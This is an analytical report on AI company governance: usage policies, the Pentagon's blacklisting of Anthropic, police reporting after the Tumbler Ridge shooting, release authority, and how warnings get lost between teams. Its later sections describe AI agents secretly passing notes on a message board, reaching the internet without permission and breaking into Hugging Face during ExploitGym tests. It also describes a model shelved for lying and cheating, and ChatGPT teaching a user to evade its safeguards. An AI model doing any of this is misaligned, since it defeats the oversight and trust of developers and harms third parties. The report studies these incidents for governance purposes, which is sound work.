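Anthropic normally requires that its staff can review any activity its software flags as suspicious, but Bedrock doesn't support this yet. For now, Anthropic therefore reduces safeguards only for Bedrock customers that have an exemption from data retention. The requirement is sensible, but its result is odd, because these are customers Anthropic has agreed to check less, on the platform where its ability to check is already most limited. It presumably grants the exemptions to customers it trusts.

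Anthropic's planned solution is a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers will store the data in their own cloud accounts, software will scan it for misuse, and by default the customer's own staff will do any human review. A bank would want to catch an employee who was using Mythos to rob it, but it would have less reason to report a project that its own managers had approved. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can have zero retention without the new monitoring.

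### The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic

In 2026, a disagreement over two contract terms led the US government to treat Anthropic as a threat to national security. The Department of Defense had been using Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

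Anthropic had already made exceptions for customers of this kind. Its "Claude Gov" models refuse less often when they handle classified material. In October 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the company planned to let customers like the Defense Department use these models for cyber operations. But Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Anthropic asked for assurances about both uses, and the government rejected any restrictions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

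The Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" terms would have taken away Anthropic's right to rule out uses of Claude that were legal but, in the company's view, too dangerous. Only the law would have limited what the military did with Claude, and the government's own lawyers would usually have been the first to interpret it.

On February 27 and March 3, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement but instead used a rarely used supply-chain security law,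 according to the administrative law blog Notice & Comment.

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic fought it in two courts, which reached opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She called the government's record of its reasons "slim".

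A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Krumins's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reports Katsas's view that the Secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology.

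Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It also says the designation has lost it billions of dollars in business. At the hearing in May, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of malice by the company.

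On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

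Katsas's worry applies more to the model than to the contract. A model that refuses an order in the middle of an operation could get soldiers killed, whereas a contract term by itself only gives the supplier grounds to object, sue or stop supplying. Anthropic could address much of the worry by promising not to change or withdraw a model without long notice, although a model trained to avoid certain tasks might still refuse one of them at a bad moment.

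Anthropic's two restrictions also depend on different kinds of knowledge. Whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets is partly a technical question, and Anthropic probably understands the model's mistakes better than its customer does. It has no such advantage in judging how much surveillance a democracy should permit, and the Pentagon has a fair argument that elected officials, rather than a software company, should decide this. That gives the Pentagon a reason to buy its AI elsewhere, but it does little to justify forbidding a defence contractor from using Claude for unrelated work such as payroll.

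Whatever the full court decides, sales directors at other developers now know that enforcing a usage policy against a powerful customer can cost a developer billions. The government's position has become rather confused. By autumn, officials were helping Anthropic choose which organisations could use its models to attack-test power grids, while the Pentagon still listed the company as a risk. On November 30, Anthropic announced that approved public-sector security teams could use Mythos 5.2 through a version of Amazon's cloud built for government work.

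### Rules that engineers have to carry out

Policy staff write the usage policy, lawyers turn it into contract terms, and engineers build software that enforces it. The Cyber Verification Program, for example, bans extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data in every tier. A ban like this takes one line to write, but to enforce it engineers need filters that can recognise extortion, and those filters will also block some honest work. Anthropic warns approved customers that they may still get refusals for work their tier allows.

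What the policy staff choose to prohibit affects how many people the rules inconvenience. For the public Fable 5.1 model, Anthropic decided to let users look for software vulnerabilities but not write code to exploit them. With that change and more precise filters, it expected its cyber safeguards to interrupt the average coding session about 60% less often. A rule's exact wording can therefore matter as much as the quality of the filter. An engineer who sees thousands of mistaken refusals may realize before the policy staff do that a rule prohibits too much.

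Sometimes engineers can't carry out a rule. On June 12, 2026, the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and required the company to keep foreign nationals from using them, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary later allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", after the company worked with the government on the risks. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

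In that case the government imposed the rule. A company can create the same problem for itself if policy staff promise a control in a published framework and engineers learn about it afterwards. Before publishing such a promise, a developer could require the engineer who would build the control to confirm in writing that it can be built, and by when. This would make some public commitments less impressive, but it would also identify those that nobody knows how to keep.

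### The Tumbler Ridge attacker's account

Misuse reviewers read conversations that software has flagged or other people have reported. If a user has broken the rules, the company can close the account. If the user seems likely to hurt someone, somebody also has to decide whether to tell the police.

In February 2026, an attacker in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, carried out one of Canada's deadliest mass shootings. The province sued OpenAI in California that September, alleging that it failed to notify the authorities about the attacker's chats, according to *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026). The province also alleges that OpenAI had flagged the chats before the attack, according to *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026).

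Other lawsuits allege more specifically that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies the claims, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

Sam Altman has apologised publicly. According to Tech Times UK, British Columbia alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it had promised. ChatGPT itself may also have failed. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that an American journalist who obtained some of the conversations found that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards.

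If the allegation about the global affairs team is true, the people who recommended a warning did their job and the failure came when the case was escalated. A global affairs team deals with foreign governments and may know whom to call. But it also has to consider the company's image, and a report to the police can lead to an embarrassing story about a chatbot that informs on its users. If OpenAI's denial is correct, the company could support it by showing who made the decision and what test that person applied.

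A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by making one person accountable for reports to the police. That person should have no public relations duties and should be reachable by reviewers within hours. The company should also require written reasons for every decision not to report, because such a decision may otherwise leave no record, while a report to the police leaves one outside the company.

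### Privacy, false alarms and the duty to warn

A company that reported every alarming conversation would mostly report harmless people. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and one in a million, or 500 people, is planning a serious attack. If the company's software flagged 90% of them and one in every 10,000 other users, it would flag 450 attackers and about 50,000 harmless people, such as those writing crime novels, venting about a boss or describing thoughts that frightened them. Fewer than 1% of the people flagged would be planning an attack.

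These numbers are invented, but real ones would probably be similarly lopsided because attackers are so rare. Mistakes can do serious harm. Armed police may arrive at the home of someone in a mental-health crisis. Other users may stop confiding in the chatbot, including some it might have persuaded to get help. And in a country where the government arrests its critics, a developer that routinely reports "dangerous" users could become a government informer.

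Alerts that remain after human review are much more likely to be real. Suppose reviewers dismiss 99% of the false alarms and keep 90% of the real ones. They would recommend reporting about 500 harmless people and 405 attackers, so about 45% of their recommendations would be right. The software's error rate is a good reason to have reviewers, but a decision to overrule them should depend on their own error rate. That rate is the relevant one in the lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge, which allege that OpenAI rejected recommendations to alert the police.

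Therapists have faced a similar choice for decades. In the *Tarasoff* case in 1976, California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. A therapist usually knows the patient's name and history and can ask more questions, while a misuse reviewer may have only a few pages of text and may not be able to tell a plan from a story. This difference supports a higher threshold for telling the police than a therapist would use, but it doesn't justify having no duty, particularly when the user has described a target, a weapon or a date.

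A developer could also share less with the police when it is less certain of a threat. If a reviewer thinks an attack is imminent, the accountable person could immediately give the police the user's identity and the relevant messages. In a doubtful case, the developer could have a second reviewer with clinical training read the conversation within a day, and stop the chatbot from discussing weapons with that user in the meantime. It could also publish how many accounts it reported, how many it considered reporting, and how often the police found a real threat. The last figure is needed to judge whether the threshold for reporting is too high or too low.

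The law could discourage AI developers from monitoring their users. British Columbia's claim is stronger because OpenAI allegedly flagged the conversations, and a developer that never looked would have had no such warning. Incident-reporting duties that depend on what a company knows can create the same incentive. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to keep fewer records and read fewer of them. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by requiring a reasonable amount of monitoring and by protecting companies that report a user in good faith but turn out to be wrong.

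## Executives and boards: who can approve or stop a release

Researchers, product managers and misuse reviewers can all object to a release, but an executive usually makes the final decision. In principle, a board of directors can overrule that executive. Outsiders have to infer the details from companies' frontier safety policies, some of which describe committees at length without making clear who has final authority.

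### How evidence reaches the decision-maker at OpenAI

OpenAI's frontier safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. In May 2026, the company published a second framework, aimed at regulators, and wrote that the older one "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests and send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company. The group judges whether the model has reached one of the danger thresholds in OpenAI's policy, and can first ask for slower, more expensive tests, such as laboratory studies by outsiders. If the model has reached a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections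 against each one and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend a release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger protections or a more limited launch. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The recommendation goes to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or somebody he designates, who decides whether to release the model and accepts whatever risk is left. That person can also decide without hearing from the group, because OpenAI specifies that the group can't "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

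In a RACI matrix, the chief executive would be accountable for the release and the Safety Advisory Group would only be consulted. The group does make two smaller kinds of decision. It approves the company's descriptions of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and it decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. The second power is useful because it stops a product manager who wants to treat a launch as minor from deciding an unclear case alone.

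In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to stop letting its leaders override the group. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a much stricter arrangement for rocket launches, where every station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the launch.

A veto would make it harder for one person to risk other people's safety. But it might change less than its supporters hope, because the chief executive appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, so he could soon replace anyone who used the veto too often. It might be better to let him overrule the group only with the board committee's written agreement. He would still be accountable for the result, and the committee would hear about the dispute before the launch. Under the current framework, the committee can review any decision, but nobody has to tell it before a launch that he has overruled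 a warning.

### Responsibility without people

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for regulators, to explain how it complies with California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU Code of Practice. The section on who is responsible for managing risk is less than a page long and assigns the responsibility to companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the Code. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk "for EU purposes". For more detail, OpenAI refers readers to the appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* that describes the Safety Advisory Group.

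This makes legal sense, since a regulator needs to know which company to fine, but it doesn't identify the executives who own particular risks, as Commitment 8 of the Code expects a company to do. OpenAI also doesn't specify what the Irish directors could do about a dangerous model. Presumably they could refuse to offer it in Europe, since their company provides OpenAI's models there.

OpenAI is more precise about who can propose changes to the document. Its list includes the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel. The legal department runs the process, and the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board both see any important change. Part of this list may be out of date. In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks,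 and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). When one team's duties pass to several others, a risk can easily be left with no one responsible for it, even if no less work gets done.

### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

At Anthropic, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer runs the frontier safety policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes the May 2025 version of this policy. Under that version, the chief executive and the officer received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The officer approved training and release decisions and had to make sure there were enough resources to carry out the policy. The two executives shared their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. The trust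 received the decision and the evidence for it before Anthropic released a model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, describes its governance commitments as similar to those in the earlier policy. The trust therefore seems to get a chance to object before a launch, which OpenAI's board committee isn't guaranteed. But being told about a decision doesn't give the trust the power to block it. The assessment also couldn't establish whether the officer's role was to make decisions or to challenge them, and an officer who did both would be checking their own work.

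During 2026, Anthropic strengthened its outside checks but weakened its commitment to pause development and deployment. In April, it authorised the trust to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. The company must also brief the trust regularly. The pause commitment had changed in February. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic doesn't commit to following those recommendations if other developers don't.

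Anthropic's reason for the change is that a pause by one careful company might make the world less safe. If other developers carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic has also promised to follow the recommendations in some situations where it is confident that its competitors are doing so. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change.

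Even if Anthropic is right about competition, it may have made its own officer's job harder. An officer without a pause rule to point to has to persuade the chief executive that stopping is worth the lost business, probably when a competitor is about to launch.

In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic says it thinks that once AI dramatically speeds up AI research, developers will probably need internal controls on every employee, "up to and including the company's CEO", so that no insider can use the models to cause a catastrophe. In November, the company told investors that it had met its threshold for this kind of acceleration. Its plan for that stage includes logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by staff. The logs might show what a chief executive had done, but someone would still need the authority to stop him.

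### How twelve companies scored

The assessment that describes Anthropic's officer comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI developers' risk management. Its researchers compared the frameworks of twelve companies with standard practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria in four areas, including governance. Scores ran from 0% for no mention of a practice to 100% for an exemplary description, and firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

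Nine of the twelve companies scored 25% or less for naming risk owners. Only Microsoft explicitly designated them, by delegating authority to particular senior executives. The median score was 0% both for having a management committee dedicated to risk and for having an executive risk officer. Yet ten companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. Companies seem much more willing to publish how they make these decisions than to identify who is responsible for the risk.

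Companies could improve their frameworks a lot by copying governance provisions that their competitors have already published. A company that adopted the best governance provision from every framework would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%.

The scores measure documents, so a company with good internal arrangements and little paperwork would score badly. A company can also break its written commitments. xAI had promised in its framework to share test results, but it released Grok 4 without the usual model report. The researchers also checked only whether a company described a process, not whether the process was good. SaferAI discloses a possible conflict of interest, because it helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. It then gave G42 90% for its risk committee, when no other company scored above 25%. G42 does list the committee's members by job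 title, so readers can judge that score.

The table compares what six developers disclosed about final authority. The entries for Microsoft, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI describe their frameworks as SaferAI assessed them.

| Developer | Who makes the final decision | Who advises or checks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or somebody he designates | The Safety Advisory Group recommends, and the board can reverse |
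| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive reports and decisions |
| Microsoft | Senior executives with delegated authority | Internal audit, though possibly only of whether staff follow procedure |
| Meta | A leadership team | Outside experts "where relevant" |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear | Unspecified "corporate governance bodies" review changes to the framework |
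| xAI | Unclear | Possibly outside experts |

A person who can stop a release also needs to know when to do so, and these companies' criteria leave a lot of room for interpretation. Meta committed to stopping development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the commitment might not cover a dangerous model that was no worse than a competitor's. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system whose risks were "material and unjustifiable". Google DeepMind set no limit on how much risk it would accept from models pursuing goals of their own, because it considered its thresholds for that danger exploratory.

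Some of these documents have changed since the assessment. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version that SaferAI had scored, and by July it had revised the new one four times. OpenAI kept its 2025 framework and added the one for regulators, while xAI published a new framework in 2026. The scores therefore reflect what companies disclosed in 2025, and Anthropic's are probably the most out of date.

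### A name, a date, a number and a tested stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a four-part test for any company that claims to have somebody who can say no. The company must name a person, rather than a committee or job title, so that someone can explain the decisions afterwards. It must give the date when the arrangement took effect. It must publish a number that somebody else could check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It must also show that someone has used this power or tested it in front of independent observers, or admit that neither has happened. If any of the four parts is missing, Rosenbacke and colleagues would publish the response as a non-answer.

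OpenAI does well on the date and partly meets the requirement for a name. Its chief executive is publicly known, but he can delegate a decision, so readers can't tell from the framework alone who approved a particular model. The number of times OpenAI's leaders have overruled the Safety Advisory Group is harder to find out, because the company promises to publish its reasoning for major releases but not the group's recommendation or whether the chief executive followed it. Employees can ask for a summary of the recommendation. OpenAI also undertakes to document the group's decisions, so it could probably count the times they were overruled without collecting any new information.

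OpenAI says it can halt a model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This is good evidence of technical control, but it would be more useful with the name of the person who gives the order and the time that person usually takes to decide.

Anthropic gives an effective date for every version of its policy and has an identifiable officer. It has stopped training and testing several times in 2026 but hasn't published who ordered those stops. Microsoft would come closer to passing if it named its designated executives. Based on their 2025 documents, Google DeepMind and xAI don't meet the first requirement.

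The test is slightly too strict about job titles. A name goes out of date when that person resigns, but staff can still use the title to work out whom to call, so a company should publish both. Three of the paper's authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they could benefit if companies adopted the idea. The requirement for a tested stop seems the hardest to satisfy with good writing alone.

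### Should companies publish a map of who decides?

The same paper recommends that each developer publish a "governance map". The map would show who can start a very large training run, release a highly capable model or let agents work outside a closed test environment. It would also show who can override each of those people and which body must be told about the override.

The best argument for the map is that a company can publish one without waiting for a law or an agreement with its competitors. The map describes how the company makes decisions, not how it builds models, so a competitor would learn little of commercial value. A hospital or bank that wants to use a model could compare maps before signing a contract. An engineer with an urgent concern would know whom to contact. Outsiders could also see if the company later took a power away from its safety officer.

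Publishing the map also lets criminals, foreign governments and angry customers see whom to pressure. The people it names may choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing very sick patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept both problems. They would judge people on how they made a decision, including whether they answered warnings in writing, and would not penalise a reasonable decision that turned out badly. They would also keep objectors' names confidential.

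A map could also be accurate about formal powers but wrong about how they are used. A committee may have a formal right to object but never use it because everyone knows what the chief executive wants. Investors and customers may then see the published map and assume that the company has dealt with the problem. In the paper's example from banking, the Swiss regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and worried about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

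These objections justify leaving out home addresses, phone numbers and details of security weaknesses, but not hiding which executive approves a release. The heads of these companies are already famous, and a determined attacker could probably guess the rest. False reassurance is a more serious danger, which a company could reduce by publishing, every six months, how many decisions people challenged and how many changed as a result.

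A map would also show how little power outsiders have. In November 2026, OpenAI began letting four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Rosenbacke and colleagues had noted a month earlier, in writing about similar plans, that no developer had yet described who outside the company could stop anything. They compare such assessors to auditors. Bank supervisors, unlike auditors, don't depend on the bank for their pay and can order it to withdraw a product.

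### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI approved one model with dangerous capabilities and cancelled the next version. On September 1, *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development of such a model until it specifies safeguards that meet the Critical standard. OpenAI released Astra that month with what it described as stronger safeguards, so someone had judged them sufficient.

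GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, promised to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, citing the Wall Street Journal). But in internal tests it was dishonest and did not reliably follow instructions. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

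The reported failures closely match warning signs OpenAI had already listed. To argue that a highly capable model won't cause severe harm on its own, the company can try to show that the model rarely deceives people and reliably follows instructions. Its framework lists lying to a user and trying to escape a closed environment as evidence against this. In 2025, GPT-4o's testers could say only that something felt slightly off, while GPT-6.1 Astra's testers apparently had specific behaviour to report. The public still doesn't know how often Astra misbehaved or how bad a result OpenAI would have accepted.

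It is less clear who made the decision. Under the framework, Altman or someone he designated would have made it after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI may instead have acted under its 2025 launch rules, which treat deception as a reason to block a launch. Public accounts generally attribute the cancellation only to OpenAI, so outsiders can't tell whether the advisory group recommended it, whether anyone argued for a release, or whether the board was involved.

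The cancellation is evidence that safety tests can stop a release at OpenAI. The company gave up a better product about a month before its planned launch, and announced the failure when it could have quietly delayed the model. But OpenAI may have lost fairly little by cancelling, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and the company had launched two other GPT-6 models the week before.

The case is much weaker evidence that anyone could stop a release against the chief executive's wishes. If Altman agreed with the testers, it shows that he was willing to cancel a model, which he always had the authority to do. A board member or safety officer would find it harder to stop a release that he wanted.

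OpenAI has since reported a bigger stop. It paused training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), which summarises a November post by Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and the company. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI also argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would create a formal decision well before release, and OpenAI would need to name the person who reads the documents and can stop the run.

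## How warnings are lost between teams

Someone with the power to stop a run can use it only if they learn about the problem in time. The first person to notice is usually a researcher, a tester or an engineer on call, and the warning may pass through several teams before it reaches anyone senior. At each handoff, someone has to receive the warning, understand it and either act on it or pass it on.

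### Four ways a handoff fails

A handoff can fail because no team is responsible for the risk. Suppose a tester notices that a model starts looking for loopholes whenever it can't finish a task. The security team handles break-ins and the research team handles test scores, so both may find the observation interesting, but neither has to act on it.

People can also receive a warning without understanding it. Whoever approved the update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users, for example, seems to have taken the expert testers' unease as a comment on style. Testers who spend weeks with a model learn which oddities matter, but a one-line summary rarely includes the reasons.

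Sometimes the person who understands a problem lacks the authority to stop the work. An engineer on a night shift might see an agent deleting files but not have permission to end the job, so the agent continues until a manager answers the phone.

At other times, nobody tells the person who can stop the work. Senior managers at UBS, for example, could have cut the bank's mortgage position but got only watered-down reports about it.

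A company needs to know which of these has happened, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, training on-call staff to interpret alerts won't help an engineer who understood the alert but had no power to act, and giving a team an off switch won't help if the team thinks nothing is wrong.

### How small losses add up

Suppose a warning has to pass from a researcher to her team lead, then to the security team, then to the head of incident response, and finally to an executive who can halt the project. If each of these four handoffs succeeds 80% of the time, the chance that the warning reaches the executive is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, so the company would lose most of its warnings.

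For 90% of warnings to reach the executive through four handoffs, people would have to pass on about 97% at each one, which is hard for busy people. Shortening the chain is easier. With one handoff instead of four, 80% of warnings arrive. This is a good reason to let the researcher pause the run herself, because her warning then doesn't have to reach anyone before the work stops.

The calculation assumes that the handoffs are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the odds at the next. Real handoffs aren't independent, partly because the same warning passes through all of them. Suppose half of all warnings are obvious and everyone passes them on, while the other half are vague and each person passes on only 60%. Each person's average across the two kinds is still 80%. About 56% of all warnings now reach the executive, more than in the original calculation, but only 13% of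 the vague ones do. A new kind of danger will often look vague at first.

Vague wording at one handoff can also give everyone who hears the warning later less reason to worry. For example, a team lead might turn "an agent got onto the internet" into "some unusual network activity".

Repeated warnings protect less than they seem to, for a similar reason. If three warnings each had an independent 41% chance of reaching the executive, the chance that at least one arrived would be about 79%. But if the same people interpret all three based on the same misunderstanding, the second and third add very little to the original 41%.

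### Who knew what before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had at least three warnings in 2026 before its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report of August 26 gives the dates, and its post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds some details.

The agents were supposed to work separately. During training in May, they found a way to leave each other notes on an internal service, which OpenAI calls a message board, and some reached the internet without permission. Agents later did the same in ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran this test with some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model the company didn't intend to release.

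| Date | Who was involved | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent was using the message board, and there were cases of disallowed internet access | Not public |
| June 27 | On-call staff | Suspicious network activity came from an ExploitGym test whose agents were using a message board | Advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5–6 | Incident responders | Someone or something had gained administrator control of the internal service | Took the service offline, then rebuilt it with tighter controls |
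| July 7 | Not public | The service was running again | Resumed the cybersecurity tests |
| July 11–13 | Nobody at OpenAI | – | Nothing, while agents broke into Hugging Face |
| July 17 | OpenAI staff | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| July 19 | Incident responders | An alert showed unusual account activity | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

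OpenAI hasn't said which team saw the activity in late May or whom it told. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes these first signs as "ignored". That may be unfair to the team, which could have reported them to somebody who did nothing. Either way, the incident response leaders still didn't know about the message board almost six weeks later.

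The delay mattered because the research model that later led the break-in was still being trained while the message board existed. OpenAI's review found that more serious kinds of unauthorised communication increased sharply during one of that model's training runs. Pausing training in late May might have prevented the model from learning this behaviour.

On June 27, the on-call staff correctly identified the source of the activity but misjudged its importance. Their mistake is understandable, since a hacking test is bound to set off security alarms. According to the technical report, they "advised" that the test could continue, which suggests that someone else had the final say. Stopping that one run probably wouldn't have prevented the breach, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that started on July 7 or later. To prevent it, OpenAI would have needed to halt the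 tests until someone worked out why the agents were cooperating.

The responders on July 5 took the service offline the same day, removed the credentials that agents had been sharing, and reported the flaw to the software's maker on July 6. Rebuilding the service also happened to wipe the message board. But OpenAI writes that the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. On-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier. This part of the warning apparently got lost between people who were all handling security incidents, rather than between departments.

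The leaders therefore saw a security flaw, and the responders fixed it. If they had known that agents were working together against the company's restrictions, they might have expected the agents to look for another way to do it. Agents did find another way, and by July 8, a day after the tests resumed, they had a new message board and internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board over the next few days and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

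The decision to restart on July 7 was probably the most damaging one, and OpenAI doesn't say who approved it. In a company with clear decision rights, before restarting, someone would have had to confirm that they knew what the agents had been doing.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI learned of its own part in the breach about a week after it happened. On July 20, investigators found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down every job using that family of research models, but on July 29 it found another version still running. Someone at OpenAI should have been responsible for keeping a list of the copies in use.

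### The 198 tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the incident none of OpenAI's models had produced a correct answer to 198 of them. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up and tried more rule-breaking methods the longer they worked on a task they couldn't solve.

ExploitGym's creators had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. METR cites their estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the flaw the agent is told to use. An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible, though, and testers have a good reason to include very hard ones, since models soon reach near-perfect scores on easier tests.

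OpenAI could have counted the unsolved tasks before July. Researchers saw 198 unsolved tasks as room for improvement. Security engineers would have recognized that hundreds of persistent agents with hacking skills had an enormous amount of time and no legitimate way to finish, but they may never have seen the number. OpenAI doesn't identify anyone whose job was to consider how agents might behave when they got stuck, so nobody seems to have been responsible for that risk.

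Monitoring had a similar gap. OpenAI already had software that read the written reasoning of many models during training and of most of its internal coding agents, but it didn't run this software on the ExploitGym tests. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called analysing agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring" and said he didn't know why leading developers weren't doing it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*). Anthropic also read its transcripts too late, and found its own incidents by searching old ones.

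The incident is therefore good evidence of three of the four failures. Nobody seems to have owned the risk from unsolvable tasks, on-call staff misjudged the June alert, and nobody told the leaders about the message board. There is much less evidence that someone wanted to stop the tests but lacked the authority. Responders shut down a service on July 5 and started stopping tests on July 19, before they had connected the tests to Hugging Face. The team that saw the first signs in May could be an exception, since the public doesn't know whether it asked for a pause.

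### What OpenAI plans to change

OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs "contributed to this incident". It plans to add four measures to its existing plan for responding to AI safety incidents:

| Planned measure | What it covers | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation triggers | Which behaviours staff must escalate, and the response for each level of severity | The receiver doesn't grasp what the signal means |
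| Escalation protocol | How warnings from software and employees reach the right people | Nobody tells the person who can stop the work |
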